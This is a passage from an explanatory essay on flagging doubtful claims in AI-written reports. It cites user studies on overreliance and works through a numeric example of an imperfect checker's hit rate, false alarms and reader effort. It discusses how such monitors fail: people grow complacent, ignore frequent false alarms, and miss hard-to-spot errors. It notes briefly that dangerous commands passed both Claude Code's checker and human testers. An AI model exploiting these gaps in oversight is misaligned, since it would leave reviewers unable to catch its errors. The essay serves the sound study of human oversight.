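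Marks can make people more suspicious of an AI's answers without helping them tell which ones are wrong. Warren and colleagues cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Green ticks, by contrast, may have made people overconfident in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Red marks worked very well in the experiment by Law and colleagues, but those marks were always right, which can't be guaranteed with a real checker.

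Some marks point people to specific work that needs doing instead of raising general doubt. Another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), highlighted the parts of AI-written code that a programmer was likely to have to edit. Programmers finished their tasks faster with these highlights and preferred them. However, the experiment measured success by speed, so it isn't evidence that they missed fewer bugs.

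### A checker that is right half the time

Suppose an AI report contains 1,000 claims and 50 are wrong. An automatic checker marks 35 of the wrong claims and 38 of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 35 | 38 | 73 | 48% |
| Unmarked | 15 | 912 | 927 | 1.6% |
| All claims | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The checker catches 70% of the errors and wrongly marks only 4% of the correct claims. About half the marks are false alarms, but a marked claim is still roughly 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one.

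How much this helps depends on what the reader would have done without it. The figures below assume that anyone who checks a wrong claim finds the error.

| Reader | Claims checked | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, no marks | 73 at random | about 4 | about 46 |
| Hurried, with marks | The 73 marked | 35 | 15 |
| Careful, no marks | All 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Careful, stops after the marks | The 73 marked | 35 | 15 |
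| Careful, starts with the marks | All 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

With the marks, the hurried reader finds almost ten times as many errors for the same work. A careful reader who treats the unmarked claims as approved misses 15 errors instead of none. Checking 700 claims at random finds 35 errors on average, the same number as checking only the marked claims. Few people check that much of a long report, so marks like these would help most readers even if they checked only the marked claims.

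Checking only the marked claims can also be reasonable. If a wrong claim would waste an hour, checking a marked claim saves 29 minutes on average, and checking an unmarked one saves 58 seconds. The 927 unmarked claims are still worth checking when the supporting passage is beside the claim and takes 20 seconds to read. When the reader has to open a page and search it for three minutes, they are worth checking only if a mistake would waste more than about three hours.

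This calculation depends on how carefully people check, and they may check less carefully after dozens of unmarked claims turn out to be correct, as they do when searching for anything rare. If they noticed only one error in three, checking an unmarked claim would save about 19 seconds, slightly less time than the check takes. The 15 remaining errors may also be unusually hard to spot, like the dangerous commands that both Claude Code's checker and the human testers let through.

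Readers can also misuse the marks by assuming that every marked claim is wrong. Deleting all 73 marked claims would remove 35 errors but also 38 correct statements, some of which might be the most surprising and useful findings in the report. The label should therefore read "check this" rather than "wrong", and show what the checker found. A note such as "The source gives a different age range" lets the reader know what to compare, which an orange line alone does not.

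The same checker becomes less useful as the AI improves. If only five of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the checker would mark three or four of them and about 40 correct ones, so more than nine in ten marks would be false alarms. Readers would soon learn to ignore the marks, much as they click through permission prompts. To keep half of its marks right, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 40 to about four without missing more errors.
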